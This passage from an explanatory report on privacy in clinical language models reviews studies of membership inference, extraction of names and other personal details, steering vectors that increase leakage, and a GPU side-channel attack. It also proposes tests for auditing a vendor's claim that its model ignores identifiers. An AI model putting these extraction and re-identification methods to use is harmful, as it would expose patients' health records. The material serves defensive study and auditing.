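Some of the reproduced text was not private, since about 36% of the matching tokens came from templates, such as section headings and standard lists of symptoms the patient does not have. Ronaghi and colleagues limited the training data to patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis to get an upper bound on the harm.

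A better attack is only part of the reason this result differs from that of Lehman and colleagues. The newer model is also much larger, generates text, and learned from records that follow patients over several years. The notes also began with the same appointment details that the attacker supplied. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences, but together they make the 2021 result a poor basis for trusting a current model.

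### Recognising a note that contains no name

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out only whether a text, such as a person's medical note, was in the training data. If a clinic trained a model on its HIV patients' notes, knowing that a person's note was included would reveal their diagnosis. The attack can work because a model often has a lower loss on texts it trained on than on similar new ones.

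*De-identification is not always enough* (Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that tries to tell which discharge summaries a classifier was trained on. The classifier assigns the 50 most common diagnosis codes and had trained on 8,066 de-identified summaries. The attack distinguished these from other summaries with an AUC of 0.79. At its best setting, the share of training summaries it correctly flagged was 47 percentage points higher than the share of other summaries it wrongly flagged.

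These notes contained no patient names for the classifier to attend to. Even conclusive proof that a model gives names no weight would therefore not remove this risk.

Cutting each note from a maximum of 4,000 tokens to its first 1,500 reduced the attack's AUC only to 0.76. It also lowered the classifier's F1 on the diagnosis codes from 0.71 to 0.65.

The attack works only if the attacker already has the person's note, and so already knows most of what it says. The attacker learns that the note was in the training data, which matters only if being in that data itself reveals something about the person.

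Researchers disagree about what such results show about removing names. In an earlier experiment that Sarkar and colleagues discuss, Vakili and Dalianis found that membership inference worked about equally well whether a model was trained on real names or on substitutes. They concluded that the attack cannot detect the benefit of replacing names. Sarkar and colleagues reply that the attack was never meant to detect that benefit, because it concerns the whole text.

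*Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy Preserving* (2024) identifies the assumption behind this dispute: replacing names treats individual words, rather than the whole record, as sensitive. Both sides can be right, because replacing names makes it harder to tell whose note it is, but someone who has the note can still test whether the model was trained on it.

### An uncertain attack on a de-identification model

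De-identification models pose a particular privacy problem because they have to learn from notes that still contain names. In *Named Entity Inference Attacks on Clinical LLMs*, Sutton, Bai and colleagues (2025) attacked one such model, AnonCAT, which had trained on 560 annotated documents from British hospitals. They passed text with the patient's name removed through AnonCAT and trained a second model to infer the name from the resulting hidden states. The second model got about 2% of names right with one guess (about 5 of 236 test examples) and up to about 8% with ten guesses (about 19 of 236).

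Sutton and colleagues describe these as names used in training AnonCAT, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The names they tested came from American records, while AnonCAT's training documents were British. The American collection has 1,304 records on only 296 patients, and the researchers divided it by file. The same patient could therefore appear in both the training and test files, so the second model may have learned some names itself. The researchers also didn't run the attack without AnonCAT's hidden states.

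The attack did worse against versions of AnonCAT trained with differential privacy. This too is hard to interpret, because those versions were also much worse at finding identifying details. F1 on that task fell from 0.976 without differential privacy to 0.653 with the strictest setting, so the hidden states may have become less informative overall. A clearer test would compare names from AnonCAT's training documents with names from similar British documents it had never seen.

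### Leaving identifiers out of the predictions

If a model memorises names by learning to predict them, one remedy is to exclude names from the words it is trained to predict. Boutet and colleagues did this with BERT and two related models. Before training, they listed the direct identifiers that a recogniser found, along with every word that occurred in only one patient's records. The models were never trained to predict a listed word, but they could still use it as context for predicting others.

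If the collection had no other lighthouse keeper, "lighthouse" would probably be on the list. "71" would not be on it if other patients were the same age, even if combining it with other details helped to identify Mr Okafor. About 60% of the distinct words in the records belonged to a single patient, but they made up less than 3% of the running text, so the models still had plenty of text to learn from.

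Boutet and colleagues then counted how many of each patient's unique words a model predicted, and used the count to guess which patients were in the training data. The table shows the share of training patients the attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of other patients, a setting at which random guessing would identify 1%.

| Model | Ordinary training | Direct identifiers replaced by "X" | Listed words never predicted |
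|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.9% | 15.3% | 1.7% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 13.3% | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.1% | 26.6% | 2.3% |

Replacing direct identifiers with "X" barely weakened the attack overall, and the attack did better against BERT. Leaving the listed words out of what the models were trained to predict brought the attack close to chance on all three models. Keeping names as context also helped RoBERTa-large predict hidden words. Its accuracy was 0.83 after ordinary training but 0.79 when "X" had replaced the direct identifiers.

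The attack is a narrow test, though, because it looks for the behaviour that the remedy suppresses. An attack based on the loss over the whole note might do better. The models could also still learn what tends to follow a name. If "Okafor" often appears near "chest pain", a model can use the name to predict the symptom, and someone who supplies the name might get the symptom back. Boutet and colleagues measured whether models predicted identifiers but did not test what the models predicted when given one. They used only 928 records, and the method has no formal guarantee.

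This remedy can work even when attention on names is high. A model trained this way could give "Okafor" a large attention weight, because the name helps predict other words, and still almost never produce the name.

### Weighting the loss word by word

Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee. The usual training method computes a gradient for each record, shortens it if it exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise. This limits how much any single record can affect the parameters, but it slows training and makes the model less accurate.

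Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs*, tried to concentrate the effect on sensitive words. Before the shortening and the noise, they weight each token's contribution to the record's gradient:

$$g = \sum_t w_t\, \nabla \ell_t$$

Here ℓ is the loss on token t. A detector marks the sensitive tokens before training. These tokens and very common function words get a weight w of 1, and all other tokens get a smaller weight, typically about 0.2.

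These weights are easy to confuse with attention weights, but they have little in common.

| | Token weight in training | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it | A detector and a formula, before training | The model, each time it reads a text |
| What it multiplies | The gradient of the loss on a token | A value vector |
| Do the weights sum to 1? | No | Yes, for each position a head updates |
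| Does it exist after training? | No | Yes, in every reading |

Yu and colleagues give names a larger weight so that sensitive words dominate a short final phase of training with very heavy noise, which should disrupt whatever the model has memorised about them. This explanation is incomplete because the noise falls equally on all parameters, and they acknowledge that their choice of weights needs more theoretical support. A vendor who says that a model "down-weights names" might have this method in mind, although it increases their weight.

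They tested the method by planting a six-digit number in GPT-2's training text and measuring how highly the model ranked it among the million possible numbers. After ordinary training on Wikipedia articles, the number ranked about 3,800th. After the extra phase, it fell to about 128,000th, while the model's ability to predict other text hardly changed. Standard differentially private training hid the number better, at about 390,000th, but took roughly 15 times as much computation and produced a worse model.

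The extra phase can't provide a privacy guarantee for earlier training done without noise. Yu and colleagues claim none for the ordinary model, but they report a privacy bound for a version first trained on text with the sensitive words masked. That first stage had no noise either, so the bound can't cover everything the model learned from a record. They also assumed in these comparisons that the detector had labelled every token correctly. In practice, if the detector missed an identifying detail, the method would give it the same small weight as an ordinary word.

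## Attention heads that carry personal data and patterns that expose it

The best evidence for using attention as a privacy signal comes from experiments that alter attention heads and measure how much personal data the model then reveals. These experiments test directly whether a head affects the output, so they avoid the main objection to heatmaps, which is that heatmaps don't show this.

### Finding the connections that produce personal details

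Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025), in *PATCH*, looked for the parts of a model it needs to reproduce personal details from its training data. They trained six small language models, with 117 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on European human rights cases. They studied three kinds of detail: names, locations, and a category they call race, which includes nationality.

For each kind, they took 1,000 passages and made an altered copy of each one. "Mr. John Smith" became "Mr. Heidi Smith", and an arrest in Berlin became an arrest in New York. They ran both versions through the model and scored every connection between an attention head and a later part of the network. The score is roughly

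$$s = (z' - z)\cdot \bar{g}$$

where z is the signal the head sends when the model reads the original passage, z′ is the signal for the altered one, and ḡ is the average gradient of the model's error with respect to the input at the receiving end. A connection scores highly only if its signal changes with the personal detail and the model's prediction depends on that signal. The score estimates what would happen if the altered signal replaced the original one, without a separate run of the model for each connection.

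PATCH takes the top 1% or 5% of connections for each of three kinds of detail and disables those that appear on all three lists. It does this by setting their signal to zero or fixing it at its average.

To measure leakage, Hughes and colleagues had each model write 10,000 passages from an empty prompt. They counted how many of the personal details in the training data appeared in those passages, leaving out any the model could already produce before training on the court cases. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

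| Defence | Personal details exposed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 9.1 |
| Editing individual neurons | 7.1% | Within 1 point of 9.1 |
| Differentially private training, ε = 8 | 5.4% | 12.0 |
| PATCH | 1.8% | Within 1 point of 9.1 |

PATCH removed about five-sixths of the leakage from this model and barely affected its general predictions. The paper is inconsistent about the overall effect, giving reductions of 80% to 86% across the models in the results section but a maximum of 65% in the abstract.

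These percentages also depend on the attack. Longer sampling would expose more details. Supplying appointment details drew out more information in Ronaghi and colleagues' experiment, and an attacker who supplied some context might likewise get more out of the edited model. Editing could also damage the way the model writes names without changing perplexity much, because names are a small share of the words in a text.

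Adding PATCH to differentially private training reduced exposure in GPT-2 Large to about 1%. But about 80% of the personal details the model still produced were in its training data, so an attacker would get few details but could trust most of them.

A heatmap would not have helped much in finding these connections, because a head that helps the model write "Okafor" after "Mr" might put all its attention on "Mr".

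### Steering heads to follow a user's wishes

A model can also reveal details from its prompt. In *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2026) tested assistants that receive a user's profile, a task and a policy on what they may share. For example, a user might not want a hotel to know about a disability, even if it is relevant to the booking.

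Writing the policy into the prompt often failed. Kim and colleagues looked at requests that a model should answer without the policy but refuse with it. On average, Gemma-3-4B behaved the same way with and without the policy in 74% of these cases.

The REPAIR method trains a simple classifier on the output of each attention head. The classifier predicts whether the model should share the requested detail, refuse because the task doesn't require it, or refuse because the user forbids it. REPAIR keeps the heads with the best classifiers and uses their votes to choose the response to each new request.

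If the vote is to refuse, REPAIR replaces the heads' outputs with their average outputs from correct refusals. If the vote is to share, it only shifts the outputs slightly away from refusal, because replacing them could erase the detail the model has to report.

The table shows the error rates under a policy that lets the assistant share health details such as allergies and medications.

| Model | Wrongly shared, prompt only | Wrongly shared, REPAIR | Wrongly refused, prompt only | Wrongly refused, REPAIR |
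|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.6% | 10.0% | 57.8% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 41.5% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.4% | 14.0% | 16.0% | 13.8% |

REPAIR mainly reduced needless refusals by the two Qwen models, though the larger one shared slightly more than it should have. It helped less with this policy than with the other three. Under a policy that allowed sharing only the user's name, wrongful sharing by Qwen2.5-3B fell from 23.7% to 4.9%, and wrongful refusals fell from 67.1% to 4.7%.

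Kim and colleagues also applied the procedure to randomly chosen heads in Qwen2.5-7B. They combined the two error rates into one figure, the square root of the sum of their squares. Under the health policy, this figure was 42.1 with the prompt alone, 31.7 with random heads and 27.7 with the selected heads, so random heads gave more than two-thirds of the improvement that the selected heads did. The choice of heads mattered much more under a policy about hobbies and other preferences, where the figures were 59.0, 53.2 and 24.5.

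The selected heads carry information about whether to answer. That is useful for controlling an assistant, but it doesn't show which words in a profile are sensitive, because whether a medication may be shared depends on the policy.

### Where a leak appears and where it starts

In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) traced names through the layers of Phi-2 after fine-tuning it on a collection of emails. They passed the hidden state from each layer directly to the model's output layer to see which token that state made most likely. The probability of the first token of a person's name began to rise only at about layer 20.

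The UniLeak method finds a fixed vector that, when added to the hidden state at the first position, makes a model more likely to write personal details. It learns this vector from text the model has generated, so it needs no access to the training data. With Llama-3-8B trained on emails from the company Enron, one attack extracted 51,810 training names when such vectors were added, up from 38,411 without them. In some other settings, the vectors reduced the number of details extracted.

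In Phi-2, the vectors greatly increased the contribution of one attention layer, around layer 31, to the prediction of names. However, when Marchyok and colleagues added a vector at one layer at a time to extract email addresses, it worked best at layer 0, before any attention had taken place, and its effect dropped sharply in the layers just after. The late layers are therefore not clearly the best place to concentrate a defence.

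So a name becomes visible in the prediction in the late layers, but what triggers it can enter at the very beginning. The output-layer test also detects only information in a form that layer can decode, so the hidden states may carry the name earlier in another form.

Subtracting the vectors reduces leakage. For GPT-Neo trained on the Enron emails, the number of names extracted by ordinary sampling fell from 21,651 to 18,089, and the text was still good. Under an attack with specially optimised prompts, the number fell from 21,884 to 366, but the text got worse, so part of that drop may have happened only because the model no longer wrote properly.

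### Are these heads specific to personal data?

Hughes and colleagues measured the overlap between the parts of the network that produce different kinds of personal detail. For each pair of kinds, they divided the number of high-scoring heads common to both by the number that scored high for either. The overlap was 54% to 96% for heads, but only 23% to 50% for connections. The models therefore seem to use many of the same heads for names, places and nationalities, but connect them differently. This may explain why earlier attempts to suppress one kind of detail by editing neurons increased the leakage of others.

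These comparisons cover only personal details. Showing that the heads are specific to such details would also require changing ordinary words, such as "chest pain" to "back pain", and checking that different heads score highly. This test is needed because the heads might help the model get any specific fact right, personal or not.

The results from UniLeak also suggest that its vector makes a model write things like email addresses in general, including the ones it has memorised. Marchyok and colleagues varied the share of personal details in their generated text that came from the training data. They found no consistent link between that share and the number of details extracted, and the best result came from text in which only 25% of the details were real.

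The important heads also differ between models. In GPT-2 Medium, many of the high-scoring heads were in layers 14 to 16, while layer 0 was highly influential in both Qwen3 models. The two Qwen3 models also shared one particularly influential head in layer 11, so related models may share some important heads. UniLeak's vectors are also specific to each model. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the search for each new model.

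REPAIR's heads did carry over between policies within one model. When Kim and colleagues trained the classifiers on a mixture of four policies, the combined error in Qwen2.5-3B was lower on three of the four than when they trained on each policy separately.

Parts of a model other than attention heads can also contribute to leakage. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) describes individual neurons that do so, some in one language and others in every language tested. PATCH and UniLeak also left some leakage behind, so editing a few heads can reduce a known leak but doesn't prove that the model has stopped leaking.

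### Guessing the training data from attention patterns

Attention can also leak information. Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) used attention weights for membership inference in *AttenMIA*. They expected attention to be more consistent from layer to layer on texts the model had trained on.

AttenMIA compares each head's table of weights with that of the head of the same number in the next layer. One of its measures tracks the average position a head attends to. For the update of position i, this is

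$$c_i = \sum_j j\,A_{ij}$$

where A holds the attention weights. Suppose a head splits its weight equally between positions 4 and 20, which gives an average of 12. If the corresponding head in the next layer puts all its weight on position 15, the average has moved by 3. AttenMIA summarises these movements over the whole text. Other measures describe how similar the two tables are, or how much the weights change when the attacker drops words, replaces them, or puts an unrelated passage in front.

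A small neural network then learns from labelled examples to distinguish training texts from others. It receives the summaries but not the words, so its input would not show whether position 4 in the Okafor note held the name or a comma.

AttenMIA reached an AUC of 0.996 against a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 32-token texts from the WikiMIA benchmark. It found 87.9% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The best earlier attack in the comparison, which uses the model's output probabilities, had an AUC of 0.922 and found 13.3%.

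The memorisation explanation is less clear. Zaree and colleagues first report that attention shifts more on training texts when the attacker alters them, but later report that it shifts less. A classifier can use a difference in either direction, but a theory of memorisation should predict which direction it takes.

### A benchmark that gives away the dates

WikiMIA takes its training texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-training texts from pages about events after the start of 2023. A method can therefore do well by recognising when a text was written, even if it reveals nothing about the model's training data.

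Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tested this in *SoK* (2024) with a classifier that counts words and uses no language model. Its AUC on the 32-token texts was 0.988, almost as high as AttenMIA's, and the most useful words were years such as "2014" and "2023". On 128-token texts, the word counter reached 0.994, while AttenMIA's best score with the 13-billion-parameter Llama model fell to 0.971.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found that just extracting the dates from each text identified 52.3% of the training texts at a 5% false alarm rate, while their own word counter identified 94.7%. These figures aren't directly comparable with AttenMIA's 87.9%, which was measured at a 1% false alarm rate, a harder standard to meet. AttenMIA may well separate training texts from other texts better than simple word counts do at 1%,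 but that wouldn't show that the additional information came from the model's training.

Attention weights depend on the words in a text, so they will differ between texts from 2014 and texts from 2023 even if the model trained on neither. A useful check would be to run AttenMIA on a model that had trained on both groups or neither. If AttenMIA still separated the groups, it would be detecting differences between the texts themselves.

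Zaree and colleagues also used MIMIR, a benchmark that draws both groups from the same collection, the Pile. This removes the gap in dates, but MIMIR then filters the texts outside the training set, removing those that overlap too much with the training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that this filter creates a new difference between the groups, even if the original split was random, because rare duplicates can remain in one group but not the other.

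The table compares AttenMIA's AUC on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with that of Meeus and colleagues' word counter. The strict version of MIMIR removes texts with more than 20% overlap in seven-word sequences. The mild version removes those with more than 80% overlap in 13-word sequences.

| Source of the texts | AttenMIA | Word counts, strict filter | Word counts, mild filter |
|---|---|---|---|
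| GitHub | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Generated mathematics problems | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| PubMed articles | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Scientific papers on arXiv | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Wikipedia | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Web pages | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

AttenMIA did best on the sources where word counts alone did best under the strict filter. This matters only if Zaree and colleagues used the strict version, as their other results suggest. In their tests, a simple attack based on the model's loss reached an AUC of 0.86 on the mathematics problems, whereas Meeus and colleagues found that such attacks did no better than chance on the mild version, excluding GitHub.

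AttenMIA scores well above the word counter, so it detects more than word frequencies. It could be detecting memorisation, or differences in style and word order that a word counter misses.

AttenMIA's AUC hardly changed on models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, and on GitHub it stayed at about 0.99. This gives a further reason for doubt, because models tend to memorise repeated text, so removing duplicates should weaken a signal that comes from memory. Zaree and colleagues conclude that removing duplicates is not enough to protect the data. The result also fits the simpler explanation that AttenMIA was detecting differences between the two groups of texts.

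For their remaining evidence, which doesn't depend on the two benchmarks for scoring, they had GPT-2 continue short passages from the web and checked how closely each continuation matched the original page. AttenMIA's scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the closeness of the match, compared with 0.32 for the best alternative. But they calculated these correlations using only the 1,000 best and 1,000 worst matches, which tends to raise them. One of the two successes they show is an alphabetical list of countries, which a model could continue correctly without having memorised the page.

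### What attacks achieve on matched texts

Wang and colleagues built a fairer test by stopping partway through a model's training. They compared texts the model had already seen with texts that came later in the same shuffled order, so the two groups should differ only by chance. Classifiers without access to the model scored between 0.49 and 0.505, close to chance, as expected. Six published attacks on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters also did no better than chance, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513.

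*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that these attacks may fail because large models usually train on each text only once or twice, among a vast number of others, and because texts inside and outside the training data often overlap.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, got somewhat better results. They matched the two groups for wording and length, and where possible for date and quality, and tested 18 attacks on models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. Attacks that learn from labelled examples, as AttenMIA does, got worse when tested on a different kind of text. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42, so a flawed benchmark can easily produce a high AUC.

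Neither study tested AttenMIA. It might do better than the attacks they tried, since it uses information from inside the model. Wang and colleagues also mention an attack that succeeds against large models but needs much more computation. Still, there is currently no good evidence that attention patterns reveal which texts a large model trained on. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports that most of the recent benchmarks it checked have similar flaws, so a high score on another new benchmark may not settle the question.

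These negative results concern the initial training of general models on huge collections, so they offer little reassurance to Harbour Clinic if it trains a model on a few thousand of its own notes. Sarkar and colleagues' attack, which did not use attention, worked fairly well against a classifier trained on a comparably small set of hospital summaries.

### What the choice of tokens can reveal

Attention patterns can expose the text that a model is reading. Many systems save time on long texts with sparse attention, which computes attention only for the tokens that seem most important, perhaps 10% of them. The system reads the keys and values of those tokens from the graphics processor's memory, so the parts of memory it reads depend on the text.

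Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) showed in *SparLeak* that another program on the same processor can pick up traces of this memory use without access to the text or the model's answer. The attack requires the system to use a fixed set of instructions that the attacker already knows, and the attacker must first learn which traces go with which kinds of text. On average, the attack correctly inferred attributes of a user's query 90.9% of the time and recovered the model's response 87.3% of the time.

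In one demonstration, Chen and colleagues changed only the illness in the query, from obesity to asthma, and the model attended to different parts of the instructions. Its attention over the instructions therefore depended on the illness, even though the instructions are public and contain nothing about the patient.

In an invented example, a model has instructions to report "symptoms, history and treatment". An attention head gives these three words weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for a patient with asthma, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 for a patient with obesity. The name of the illness gets a weight of 0.01 in both cases. An observer who knows the usual patterns can still tell the two patients apart from the weights on harmless words, even though no single weight marks a sensitive word.

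The attack depends on sharing a processor, so a clinic that ran its model on hardware nobody else could use would not be exposed. Ordinary attention doesn't leak in this way because it reads the keys and values of every available token. Chen and colleagues added randomness to the selection of tokens, which made the attack less effective but also worsened the model's answers.

The same problem could arise if Harbour Clinic published the attention weights for the Okafor note with the name's column blanked out. Each row sums to 1, so anyone could work out the missing weight by subtraction. The remaining weights would also depend on the name, though none of these studies tested whether someone could recover a name from such a table.

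## How to test a claim that a model ignores identifying content

Suppose the vendor writes that "our clinical model down-weights identifying content." Harbour Clinic can't test this claim because the vendor hasn't said what the down-weighting should change. The clinic can ask the vendor to replace it with four claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

| Claim | Test | What a failure shows | What a pass shows |
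|---|---|---|---|
| The outputs don't depend on identifiers | Swap names and dates and keep the rest of the note fixed | The model uses the swapped detail | The detail changed outputs by less than a stated amount on notes like these |
| The hidden states don't reveal identifiers | Train a classifier to read them from the states | Someone who obtained the states could recover the detail | This classifier couldn't read the detail from this vector |
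| The trained model hasn't memorised identifiers | Plant invented records in the training data, then try to extract or detect them | Training stored something about individual records | These attacks missed these records |
| Nobody can link released text to a patient | Try to re-identify the patients | At least some patients are exposed | This attacker, with this background information, failed |

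A model might pass the swap test because it gives the same diagnosis whatever the patient's name is, but still fail the extraction test because it reproduces the patient's old notes for anyone who types in his name and date of birth.

### Swapping the name

Suppose the model predicts the chance that a patient is having a heart attack. The auditor edits one detail of the Okafor note at a time and reruns the model. Any edit can change a prediction slightly, so as a control the auditor first adds a harmless detail, the name of the consulting room. The room names are chosen to be about as common in ordinary text as the surnames. The results are invented.

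| Edit | Predicted chance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | – |
| "Okafor" to "Mensah" | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| "Okafor" to "Whitfield" | 0.76 | −0.06 |
| "3 March" to "9 March" | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| "Harbour Clinic" to "Meadow Clinic" | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Control: "Juniper Room" to "Magnolia Room" | 0.84 | +0.02 |
| "troponin raised" to "troponin normal" | 0.23 | −0.59 |

Changing "Okafor" to "Mensah" had no more effect than changing the room, but changing it to "Whitfield" had a larger effect. Okafor and Mensah are both West African surnames, so the model may be using what a name suggests about ethnic origin, which is a different problem from recognising one man. The clinic's name matters a good deal, perhaps because the model has learned that Harbour Clinic treats heart patients. The troponin edit checks that the test can detect a word the model does use.

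The auditor should change every mention of the name and choose a replacement surname with the same number of tokens, so that later tokens keep their positions. The auditor should also shift all dates in a note by the same number of days, since the time between two blood tests is clinical information. A model that ignored all identifying content, including age, would diagnose less accurately, so changing "71" to "35" ought to change the prediction. This test therefore can't separate the use of age for diagnosis from its use for anything else.

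One note can't settle whether the name matters in general. For each of many notes, the auditor can subtract the size of the control change from the size of the name change. If these differences have a standard deviation σ, and the true average difference is δ, the number of notes needed is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With σ = 0.04, an auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about 126 notes if the average difference is one percentage point, 502 if it is half a point and 12,544 if it is a tenth of a point. The notes should come from different patients, because repeated notes about one person add less information.

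A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the name has no effect. Suppose the clinic decides beforehand that it will tolerate an average difference of up to half a point, and the auditor measures a tenth of a point. With 50 notes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.0 to +1.2 points, so the true difference could be more than twice the limit. With 502 notes, the interval runs from −0.25 to +0.45, which is within the limit, so the model passes.

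An average can also hide a few patients for whom the name matters a lot. Even if none of the 502 diagnoses flips when the name changes, up to about 0.6% of diagnoses in general, or 60 notes in every 10,000, might still flip.

Models that write text usually choose words partly at random, so the auditor should run the unedited note several times to see how much the output varies without any edits. If the vendor's software deletes names before the model reads the note, a model run without this randomness should give exactly the same output after a name swap. Any change would mean the software had missed a mention of the name.

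### Reading names from hidden states

A probe is a classifier trained to read information from a model's hidden states. To test for names, the auditor could take 2,000 notes from different patients, insert into each a surname chosen at random from a list of 50, and run the notes through the model. The auditor would then train the probe on the hidden states from half the notes and use it to predict the surnames in the other half. Because the surnames are random, the rest of the note offers no clue. Random guessing would get about 20 of the 1,000 test notes right, so 40 correct predictions would be strong evidence that the hidden states reveal the surname.

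This design avoids the weakness in Sutton and colleagues' attack, where the same patient could appear in both the training and test files. But it also removes any link between the name and the rest of the record. A further probe should therefore test for real attributes, such as sex or ethnic origin, in notes from which the auditor has deleted the words that obviously reveal them.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different names almost certainly produce different hidden states in a text-generating model. The probe measures how easily somebody could read the name from those states. The auditor should run it on every vector that the system stores or sends elsewhere, because information that is hard to read from one vector may be easy to read from another, as Liu and colleagues found with race.

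If the probe succeeds and the swap test finds no effect, the name is present in the hidden states but hardly affects the diagnosis. If the probe fails, a larger probe or one trained on more notes might still succeed.

### Planting invented patients

To test for memorisation, the vendor can invent 200 patients, write realistic notes about them with random record numbers, and toss a coin for each patient to decide whether their notes go into the training data. After training, an auditor tries to extract the record numbers and to tell which patients' notes the model was trained on. Because of the coin toss, the two groups of patients differ only by chance. This avoids a flaw in many membership benchmarks, where the texts used in training differed in other ways from the texts left out.

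Some of the planted notes should appear several times, as copied text does in real records. The attacker should also get the details that a billing clerk or relative would have, because the attack's success depended on them in Ronaghi and colleagues' experiment. Harbour Clinic buys a finished model, so it can't plant notes itself and would have to ask the vendor for its results.

Even a well-designed attack that fails is weaker evidence than a differential privacy bound. Write M for the training procedure, D for the training data and D′ for the same data without one record. Differential privacy guarantees that, for any set S of possible trained models,

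$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

where δ is now a tiny allowance for failure. Let S be all the models for which some attack answers "yes, this record was in the training data". The probability on the left is then the attack's hit rate, and the one on the right is its false alarm rate.

If we ignore δ, an attack with a false alarm rate of 1% can have a hit rate of at most 2.7% when ε is 1, or about 20% when ε is 3. This limit holds for every attack, including ones not yet invented. At ε = 8, the value in Hughes and colleagues' comparison, the limit is far above 100%, so it doesn't restrict the hit rate at that false alarm rate. A vendor who advertises differential privacy without stating ε has therefore given very little information about how well the data is protected.

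Attacks instead give a lower bound on ε. An attack that finds 10% of the planted records with a 1% false alarm rate implies that ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3, apart from sampling error. If it finds only 1% at the same false alarm rate, it implies only that ε is at least zero, which is always true. That result doesn't limit how many records a better attack could find.

The bound usually applies to one record, so if Mr Okafor has 20 notes in the training data and each counts as a record, the ε for him as a patient can be 20 times as large. The bound also covers only what the model learned in training, so a model trained with perfect privacy can still repeat a name from a note in its input.

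### Trying to identify the patients

The remaining claim is about text that leaves the clinic, such as redacted notes. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) tested it in *DIRI* on notes about heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. They redacted the notes with three tools and trained language models to match each note to the right patient in a database of several thousand.

One model turned the redacted note into a vector. Another did the same for each patient's profile, a table of details such as sex, date of birth, address and record number. The system then chose the profile whose vector had the largest dot product with the note's. The researchers trained a new version of this attack for each tool and level of redaction, so it could learn what that tool tended to miss.

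The table shows how often the system picked the right patient as more of the text was masked. Morris and colleagues plot the results for Philter and the BiLSTM-CRF as curves and describe them only by comparison.

| Redaction tool | Up to 5% of text masked | 5–15% masked | Over 15% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, a transformer | Falls from about 90% to about 40% | Fewest matches | Fewest matches, but still 9% with over 20% masked |
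| Philter, rules and word lists | Falls gradually | Most matches for most of the range | Fewer than the BiLSTM-CRF |
| BiLSTM-CRF, a recurrent network | Falls gradually | Fewer than Philter for most of the range | Most matches |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Philter and the BiLSTM-CRF. ClinicalBERT and the BiLSTM-CRF give a confidence score for each word, so the researchers could mask the most obvious identifiers first. Philter doesn't, so they masked its flagged words in random order. The BiLSTM-CRF was at a disadvantage because it was built for Dutch records.

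Even for the best tool, 9% is a poor result, since a random guess would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. About half the correct matches on heavily masked notes came from quasi-identifiers. In one case, age, gender and city of origin were enough to identify a patient because no other patient in the database had all three.

The 9% may not apply elsewhere. The researchers chose notes that contained many of the details in the profiles. When they had taken the first note for each patient and read 128 tokens of it, the system identified only 5%. The attack also needed the profiles and tens of thousands of other notes redacted in the same way, all of which a hospital has but most outsiders don't. Jiang and colleagues' attack, which had to infer the patient's details from the note, succeeded far less often.

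However, the attacker was not very capable. The two models had 125 million and 111 million parameters, and each training run took about ten hours on one graphics processor. About half of the lightly masked notes that the models matched to the wrong patient still contained obvious identifiers, such as an address, a record number or a date of birth. A larger model would probably have used those identifiers.

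*Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025), a later study of re-identification attacks, uses a language model to fill in the gaps that redaction leaves. It proposes running the attack before release to find documents that need more redaction. Its experiments use Wikipedia pages, court rulings and synthetic clinical notes, so they can't show how many real patients the attack would identify.

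A redaction tool's published accuracy may not hold for the clinic's own notes, so it may not be a substitute for these tests. In *Examining the Generalizability of Pretrained De-identification Transformer Models on Narrative Nursing Notes*, Chen, Bokhari and colleagues (2024) trained a RoBERTa model on discharge summaries and applied it to 1,334 nursing notes from a different source. Its F1 at separating identifiers from other words fell from 0.978 to 0.932. The model missed 57 of 3,336 identifiers, or 1.7%. If each of the 57 was in a different note, 7% of the notes that originally contained identifiers would still contain one after redaction.

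*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a much worse case, in which a trained model found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes and dictionary tools found 97%. The human annotations used to score these tools can also be wrong. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports identifiers that both the tools and the annotations missed. A tool could therefore score perfectly against such annotations and still leave identifiers in the notes.

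### The two HIPAA routes

HIPAA is the main US law on the privacy of health records. It gives a hospital two ways to de-identify them, and neither depends on the attention weight a name receives in a model.

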